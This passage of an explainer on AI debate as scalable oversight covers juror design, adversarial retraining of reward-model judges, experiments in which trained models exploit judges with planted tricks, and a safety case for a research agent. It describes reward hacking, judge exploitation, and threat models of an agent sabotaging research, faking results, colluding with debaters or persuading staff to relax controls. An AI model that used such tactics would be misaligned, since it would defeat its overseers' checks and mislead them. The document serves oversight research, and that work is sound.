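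In debate, it is important to draw a new jury at random for each question. If 10% of potential jurors always get a certain question wrong, a single random juror is wrong 10% of the time, but the majority of a random jury of five is wrong only about 0.9% of the time, because jurors who make the mistake are usually outvoted. But if 60% of potential jurors always get a question wrong, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time. Debaters trained against juries would therefore be rewarded for finding mistakes that most people make. Diversity among jurors helps only if it reduces the proportion who make the same mistake. For example, five biology graduates from one university may all have learned the same wrong rule about crossover trials, while a statistician on the jury might not have.

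Weighting votes can help when jurors differ in ability. If juror *i* is right with probability *p*ᵢ and errors are independent, the best weight for that juror's vote is log(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)). For example, if three jurors are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, a simple majority is right 79% of the time. Under the best weights, the strongest juror outvotes the other two together, so the group is right 90% of the time.

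A debater has to mislead two of these jurors to win a simple majority, but under the best weights it only has to find a question that the strongest juror gets wrong. The weights are based on past accuracy, and a debater can steer towards topics where past accuracy is a poor guide. *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* raises the related problem that the people who assign the weights may misjudge the reviewers' competence.

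Weighting jurors by their stated confidence requires no track record. It produced the best human results in Carro and colleagues' experiments, but nobody had trained the debaters to make misled jurors feel certain. Carro and colleagues consider their jury results preliminary.

Whether jurors should discuss the case is also an open question. Discussion lets a juror who has spotted a trick explain it to the rest, but it can also spread a persuasive mistake. A cautious design would collect independent votes before discussion and votes again afterwards, so the team could see whether discussion had corrected or created errors on the questions under attack.

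### Changing the rules of the debate

Besides training judges to notice tricks, researchers can sometimes add a rule that prevents them. Cross-examination, for example, stops a debater from giving a word one meaning early in the debate and another later. It doesn't correct false beliefs that judges already hold. UK AISI asks whether the benefit of cross-examination would replicate in human experiments. Researchers could test this now with human judges and AI debaters, since software can return the debaters to an earlier state for questioning. They would give the attacker questions with ambiguous wording and compare judges' error rates with and without cross-examination.

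Length limits, such as the one in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, work in a similar way. They disadvantage honest arguments that need more space. If a claim takes 180 words to defend and the limit is 100, even discerning judges may reject it for lack of an explanation. The honest-argument test should therefore include claims whose defenses barely fit the limit and some whose defenses exceed it.

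A protocol can also keep judges away from questions that people are known to get wrong. This is simpler than Irving's rejection rule, which is for errors in unknown places. The judge in the earlier example is wrong on half of all questions about crossover trials and right about everything else. If either debater could send such questions to a statistician who was always right, the error rate would fall from 1% to zero.

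Sending questions on the blocked topic to someone else is safer than deleting them. If debaters could delete them, a dishonest one could remove the evidence for a true claim about a drug tested mostly in crossover trials. Someone also has to decide which questions are on that topic, and a debater who benefits from the judge's mistake will avoid the word "crossover" and say instead that the patients "received both treatments".

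### Retraining a model judge

Developers can train model judges far more intensively than human judges by finding inputs that fool the judge and correcting it on them, which is called *adversarial training*. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this on reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. Their attacker edited a worse answer until the reward model scored it above a better one. It could make up to 512 rounds of edits and test 256 variants in each.

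They combined several kinds of training, including examples with scrambled characters or swapped words and examples with irrelevant sentences inserted.

| Attack | Success before training | Success after | In the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambling characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | Yes |
| Swapping words, guided by the model's internals | 95.3% | 64.7% | Yes |
| Inserting an irrelevant sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% | Yes |
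| Swapping in words that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% | No |

*Results for reward models, from Tamber and colleagues. For the inserted sentence, success means any rise in the score.*

The last row is a held-out attack test, which the retrained model failed almost completely. The attack needed 83 rounds of edits on average instead of 49. Tamber and colleagues point out that smaller attack budgets make success rates look artificially low, so a team with a weaker attacker could have wrongly concluded that the retrained model was safe.

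Retraining slightly reduced average accuracy on two benchmarks of ordinary comparisons, from 63.3% to 62.9%. Tamber and colleagues then trained one language model with the original reward model and another with the retrained one. A separate model compared their outputs and preferred those from the model trained with the retrained reward model in 46.3% of cases and those from the other in 42.6%, a small but statistically significant improvement. The benchmarks do not single out unusual or difficult honest answers, so they cover only part of the honest-argument test.

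*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) automates the search by training an attacker with reinforcement learning to find answers the reward model overrates. Adding those answers to the training data made the reward models harder to hack. According to the paper, earlier researchers had combined several reward models, which slowed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

### Why the debater moves on

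Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, show what happens when a developer closes one gap. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with another model as the only judge, and counted how often the trained model used any of 14 known tricks, such as answering with a single bracket or with the words "Thought process:". The model rarely used these tricks on its own, so the researchers first planted them in its training examples.

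A trick's *exposure* is the number of times per training step that the model uses it and the judge accepts it. At 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 4% of answers and is accepted 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that is accepted 90% of the time but appears in 0.3% of answers has an exposure of about 0.7. In all 12 main runs in which the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. That trick also had the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of those runs.

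In four more runs, the researchers blocked one trick by rule. In two of them, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, but the model had been exploiting a different trick and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the trick that the model had exploited, and it switched to another. This delayed the exploitation by only 10 of the 300 training steps in one run and 20 in the other, because another trick was already earning rewards at nearly the same rate.

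Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the one with 93.3% accuracy was exploited in one. Some judges resisted exploitation, including one that accepted each planted trick on at most 0.4% of the problems and was never exploited. But the experiments used a very small model, counted only known tricks, and had no opponent arguing against the solver.

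More capable judges do not solve the problem either. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* reports that larger judges in a model family were still fooled, though less thoroughly than smaller ones. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that training with judges that reason before answering produced better models, but those models also learned to produce adversarial outputs that raised their scores on other benchmarks. The paper recommends updating judges continually instead of freezing them.

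A toy experiment shows how well continual retraining can work under ideal conditions. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a judge sees only 4 of the 36 tiles of a picture, and a powerful program chooses which ones. A judge trained on random tiles recognised 60.6% of handwritten digits from random tiles. When the researchers retrained the judge at every step on the tiles chosen against it, it learned how the program selected tiles and reached 95.8% with a lone consultant and 92.3% in a two-turn debate.

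That judge received the correct label after every attempt. Nobody has such labels for the tasks that debate is meant to supervise, so a developer can retrain a judge only on questions with known answers and hope that the lessons carry over. The post adds that human judgement, from people or from a model that imitates them, can be trained only in a limited way without creating new alignment problems. A judge trained to reject whatever its trainers label as wrong also learns their mistakes.

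### Testing a remedy on the biology graduates

Suppose the red team has found five kinds of misleading argument. The team could train a group of graduates on four kinds and test it on the fifth, then repeat this with a new group until each kind has been left out once. If errors fall from 9% to 3% on the familiar kinds but only to 8% on the omitted one, the graduates have learned to recognise particular tricks. Even success in all five tests covers only manipulations that the red team thought of. The attacker therefore also has to search again from the start, with the same budget as before, using verdicts from the trained graduates.

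For the honest-argument test, the specialists could choose true claims whose arguments resemble the tricks in the training. Graduates who have learned to distrust jargon should see a sound argument that needs technical terms, and those who have learned to distrust long arguments should see one that needs many steps. An untrained group judges the same claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false rejections from 5% to 10.8%, the team needs about 340 verdicts from each group, which would cost about $1,000 at $1.50 a verdict.

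## Testing judges during debate training and stating the result in a safety argument

The tests so far use questions that researchers choose in advance, even when an attacker writes the arguments. Once a developer starts training debaters, it can also test judges on the leaf questions those debaters raise, by comparing ordinary verdicts with slower, better-informed ones.

### Sampling the questions that debaters raise

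Suppose the team behind the literature review has trained two debaters and wants to know how often the biology graduates misjudge their debates. The team runs 600 debates on the kinds of question the system will have to answer and saves the leaf question that ends each one, along with everything the judge would read. A graduate answers each leaf question in the usual ten minutes. Two specialists then work separately on the same question for an hour each, using the study's raw data, and resolve any disagreement. The specialists shouldn't know the graduate's verdict, and they should form a view from the data before reading the debaters' paragraphs, because an argument that misled the graduate may mislead them too.

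If the specialists disagree with the graduates on 12 of the 600 questions (2%), the team can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate over all such debates is below about 3.2%. At $100 an hour, the specialists would cost $120,000.

This is still an average-case test, but it now averages over the right questions because the debaters supply them. The factor *W* from the earlier calculation is therefore 1, and any trick the debaters have learned appears in the sample as often as they use it. The team still needs a red-team test to look for tricks the debaters have not found yet.

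The team can save expert time by reviewing doubtful verdicts more closely than the rest. *SynthAVE* (2026) does this for automatically generated labels in online shopping. An expert reviewed every label on which the automatic checks disagreed and a sample of the rest. The disputed labels made up 11.1% of the total, and most were wrong. The combined estimate of the error rate after review was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from 1.0% to 3.3%. In a debate system, several graduates could answer each leaf question, and specialists could review every split vote and a random sample of the unanimous ones. The specialists need to sample unanimous votes because a debater who has found a systematic error will often win unanimously.

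### When the slower verdict is wrong too

The 12 disagreements are the graduates' errors only if the specialists are always right. If the specialists were wrong on 4 of the 12, the graduates made 8 mistakes. If the specialists were right on all 12 but both groups were wrong on another 20 questions, the graduates made 32 mistakes, an error rate of 5.3%, and the test missed 20 of them.

Checks on AI systems often run into this problem. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), when nobody knows how reliable the human labels are, one label per item is generally not enough to determine accuracy, so researchers need repeated or adjudicated labels, or further assumptions. The 2.1% figure in *SynthAVE* depends on the expert being right, and with only one expert, the researchers could not check whether a second person would have agreed.

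Extra time and money remove only some causes of error. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in human supervision. Slower verdicts ease two of them, limited attention and limited expertise, but do much less for a third, biased judgement. Recchia and colleagues found that online research made people more confident in a system's answers even when the answers were wrong. UK AISI lists it as an open problem whether giving raters more time helps alignment at all, since they would then produce fewer verdicts.

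Specialists may also be biased. Irving gives the example of automated safety research, where many organisations plan to use scalable oversight and people like to believe that a new safety scheme will work. People who have spent years on such schemes may be the most hopeful. Whole fields can also be wrong for decades. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists believed carried light. Even with unlimited time, a panel of the best physicists of 1880 would probably have concluded that it existed.

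The team can estimate how often the specialists err by giving them questions with known answers. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests two sources of such questions. One is completed research whose results came out after the AI system's training data ends. The other is tasks that are easy for experts but hard for other people, which are useful for testing graduates but not specialists. The trained debaters would argue about the completed research, and the specialists would judge the debates without knowing the results.

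Some questions are too broad for any single specialist to answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses *complementary labels*, where an expert only rules out one answer. Suppose a question has four possible answers, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, each with equal probability. If the judge chose a wrong answer, the expert has a one-in-three chance of ruling it out. So if experts rule out 2% of a judge's answers, the judge's error rate is about 6%. The method doesn't help with yes-or-no questions, because ruling out one answer means knowing that the other is correct.

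### Results that go out of date

A judge's error rate is measured against the debaters at one point in training, and further training changes them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* tested a weakened version of its frozen model judge with an added round of rebuttal. This judge's verdicts started out worse than the normal judge's but deteriorated at about the same rate. A single measurement can't show this rate, which the paper suggests may matter more than the starting level for keeping the trained system accurate.

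Measuring changes in judges' error rate during training is expensive. If the true rate doubled from 1% to 2% between two points in training, samples of 600 questions would contain about 6 and 12 errors, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the team would need about 1,800 questions at each point, which would cost $360,000 each time in specialists' fees.

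The team can better choose when to sample debates by checking whether the debaters are still changing. A steady win rate is poor evidence that they have settled, because both sides may be improving equally fast. Kenton and colleagues therefore matched each player against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The critic stopped improving consistently after about 25% of training and the solver after about 40%. A sample taken after both players reach that stage should stay relevant for longer.

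Changes in the questions themselves take less work to detect, since nobody needs to know the right answers. If 95% of the new leaf questions come from the old mix, 5% are of a new kind, and judges do as well as before on the old kinds, the error rate can have risen by at most 5 percentage points. In a discussion of the UK AISI team's safety case for debate, a team member described looking for protocols that report uncertainty when debates move too far from the questions people usually get right.

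Wei Dai objected that debaters could steer judges into unfamiliar situations during training, where a person might answer in confusion or need long philosophical reflection. The reply compared human judgement to Newtonian physics, whose limits physicists noticed long before they had a replacement. Judges who cannot answer a question may still recognise that it is beyond them, and the system can then decline to answer. Declining protects against false answers, but a developer that needs to answer such questions to keep up with competitors may not accept the restriction.

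### Checking an error rate without an answer key

In the comments on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Dai asked how anyone could verify ε, the assumed limit on human error, when many of the questions judges face have no known correct answer. Irving suggested comparing ordinary answers with those of better-resourced teams, and setting ε as high as the task can tolerate. The comparison works only if the developer knows the distribution of questions on which it measures errors. Irving called that hard, but it is easy for the induced distribution, because the debaters generate the questions. Setting ε high does not show that people's errors are below it.

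The two replies are more useful together. Suppose the review stops reaching conclusions when ε exceeds 6%, so the team sets ε at 5%. Its slower verdicts show that the graduates disagree with the specialists on less than 3.2% of leaf questions. The graduates' error rate is at most this disagreement rate plus the specialists' own error rate, so it stays within 5% if the specialists are wrong on no more than 1.8%. If the specialists correctly answer all 200 questions in a test with known answers, their error rate on such questions is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence. The graduates' error rate is then below 4.7%, with a joint confidence of about 90% because either of the two limits could be wrong.

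The 1.5% comes from questions that someone eventually settled. The calculation assumes that specialists do equally well on unsettled questions, which are the ones the developer needs debate for.

### A safety case built on debate

An error rate is only one part of the argument behind a developer's decision to use a system. A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They consider the danger that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

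Their argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the company uses the agent.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, explains that splitting an argument in this way lets different groups work on its parts in parallel. He places the approach between testing alone, which cannot cover every case in advance, and a full proof that a system always behaves well, which seems infeasible. Theory establishes what is true of a fully trained debater, and experiments test whether training has reached that point.

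Human judges enter under the second claim. Buhl and colleagues need human answers to have "bounded systematic error", and they also need any model that imitates the judges to reproduce those answers closely enough. Their main worry about the imitation is that the model might deliberately misreport human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. For the human part they propose three kinds of evidence:

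- trial debates with people as judges;
- comparison with the right answers in areas such as mathematics, where somebody can check them;
- in other areas, a check that judgements look roughly reasonable and do not show known biases.

They attach three doubts to this evidence.

The sketch does not say how low the judges' error rate must be. For prover-estimator debate, the earlier calculation put the limit at about 3.1% in an easy case and 0.012% in a harder one, and it gave weaker protection against a debater who lies only occasionally. Judge errors can also hide a failure of training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff, which is at least 1/16 in the easy case if she is honest and can prove her claims. That test assumes exact answers at the leaves. If judges were wrong in her favour on 1/16 of leaf questions,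 a dishonest Alice could reach the same payoff.

**Do results transfer to areas where nobody can check the answers?** Kenton and colleagues expect plausible but unsound arguments to be much harder for a model judge to detect where there is no objective answer. Evidence of transfer between topics is thin. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit of debate carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so there is no evidence that the rise was more than chance.

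Checking judges against a list of known biases cannot reveal unknown ones. Red-team tests and samples of the debaters' own questions can, if the people who supply the reference answers do not share the bias.

Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They are tentatively optimistic that it would improve with better tools, the right number and type of judges, and debaters who can block questions that people tend to get wrong. But they conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

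### Why some errors are acceptable

The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it run for around 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. They call this setting *low-stakes*, meaning that a few decisions can do only a little damage.

The agent also keeps training while the company uses it. Debates cover every answer and action, and the developers retrain it at regular intervals on the results. Let *r* be the most harm a single decision can do, *k* the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, *T* the total number of decisions and *ε′* the share of errors that the debate game leaves uncorrected. In the continuous version of their claim, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows in proportion to

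*rk*√*T* + *rε′T*.

The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations, and it grows slowly. The second is the loss from errors that debate cannot detect. With *k* = 10 and *ε′* = 1%, and ignoring constant factors, the terms are equal after a million decisions, at 10,000*r* each. After 100 million decisions, the second is ten times as large as the first. Retraining doesn't reduce the second term, because the same judges supply the training signal.

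Nobody can tell which errors remain or what they would lead to, so Buhl and colleagues treat each one as the worst action available to the agent and ask how many such actions sabotage would take. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs 30 bad ones to produce a convincing false paper. If 1% of its actions are bad and they occur independently, it reaches 30 in fewer than one run in a million. At 2% the chance is about 1 in 50, and at 3% it is about 1 in 2.

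Assuming that errors are independent is generous when the agent might be working against the company. An average error rate of 1% could mean 30 bad actions in a third of all runs and none in the rest. The safety case therefore needs a limit on errors within each run, which a low average over many runs does not provide. Buhl and colleagues require runs to be isolated, because otherwise the agent could spread its sabotage over several of them.

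The developers check the finished paper more strictly by running several debates on it with a version of the model trained for checking, and they use the paper only if it passes every debate. If a false paper had an independent 20% chance of passing each debate, it would pass five debates about 1 time in 3,000. But a paper that exploited a systematic error could easily pass all five.

In the discussion of the safety case, one of its defenders at UK AISI agreed that the low-stakes claim was the weakest part. The arrangements behind that claim might not hold, because the agent could persuade staff to relax them or interfere with its own retraining.

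### When one error is too many

The third and fourth of the four claims fail in a high-stakes setting, where a few errors can cause great harm. The fourth fails by definition. The third fails because retraining corrects an error only after it happens, so the developer can no longer rely on retraining to handle new situations or a system that behaved well in training only to avoid being changed.

The argument fails even at an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that makes 100,000 decisions, each of which could be disastrous, will cause about 10 disasters. To keep the chance of any disaster below 1%, the error rate has to be below about 1 in 10 million. Showing that by sampling would take about 30 million verdicts without a mistake, which would cost $45 million even at $1.50 each, and somebody would have to know the right answer to every question.

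Buhl and colleagues hope that two approaches will help in such settings. First, a developer could apply the training procedure to proposed actions before the system carries them out, and generate many proposals to reduce the harm further. Second, the methods needed to show that a debater is not holding back in training might also help find situations where it would behave badly. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes where mistakes matter most. That may be true when nobody is trying to mislead them, but a dishonest system would look for high-stakes cases where people still make mistakes.

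### Stating the evidence

A statement of evidence should report wrongly accepted claims separately from wrongly rejected ones, because wrong acceptances are usually more dangerous. In three sets of nearly 1,000 debates each in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 67% to 80% of the model judges' errors came from accepting wrong answers.

The safety argument should also say what the tests had in common. Suppose a trial debate, a red-team test and a sample of the debaters' own questions each have a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8%. If the same specialists supply the right answers for all three and share the weakness, that chance could be as high as 20%. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that overlooking such links can make a safety assessment overconfident even when every piece of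 evidence is sound.

For the literature review, a careful statement might be:

> Biology graduates with two days' training judged 600 leaf questions, drawn at random from debates about this review at the end of debate training. Each graduate gave one verdict per question in ten minutes, after reading one paragraph from an attacker and one from its opponent. The attacker and opponent were copies of one model, trained on 50,000 graduates' verdicts. The graduates disagreed with two specialists on 12 questions (2%), accepting a false claim in 9 cases and rejecting a true one in 3. The specialists made no mistakes on 200 similar questions with known answers. If they do as well on unsettled questions, the graduates' error rate is below 4.7%, with about 90% confidence. In a separate test, we gave one copy feedback from 1,000 further verdicts and rewarded it for misleading the graduates, while the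 other copy replied. The graduates made 8 errors on 300 questions with known answers. The same specialists supplied the answers in both tests, and we have not tested stronger attackers or other reviews. The result lapses if we train the debaters further or their leaf questions change.

An overclaimed version of the same evidence might be:

> Experts have confirmed that human judges are 98% accurate in debates, so no AI system can deceive our reviewers and the system is safe to use.

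| Overclaimed wording | Fault |
|---|---|
| "Experts have confirmed" | The specialists only agreed with the graduates, and both groups may share a mistake. |
| "human judges" | The team tested biology graduates with a particular training and time limit. |
| "98% accurate" | This is the rate of agreement in one sample. The evidence allows an error rate of up to 4.7%, and more if the specialists do worse on unsettled questions. |
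| "in debates" | The graduates answered leaf questions from one review, at one point in training, and did not judge whole debates. |
| "no AI system can deceive" | The team tested two copies of one model and one attacker with a limited budget, always against an equally trained opponent. |
| "so the system is safe to use" | Safety also depends on the protocol, on whether training has settled and on how much harm a wrong answer can do. |

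Even the careful statement covers only wrong answers, so a debater can still convey unrelated information while winning with a correct one. Holland and colleagues propose a check for small misstatements that persist over many rounds, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. A developer worried about what the system could persuade its reviewers of would need separate evidence.
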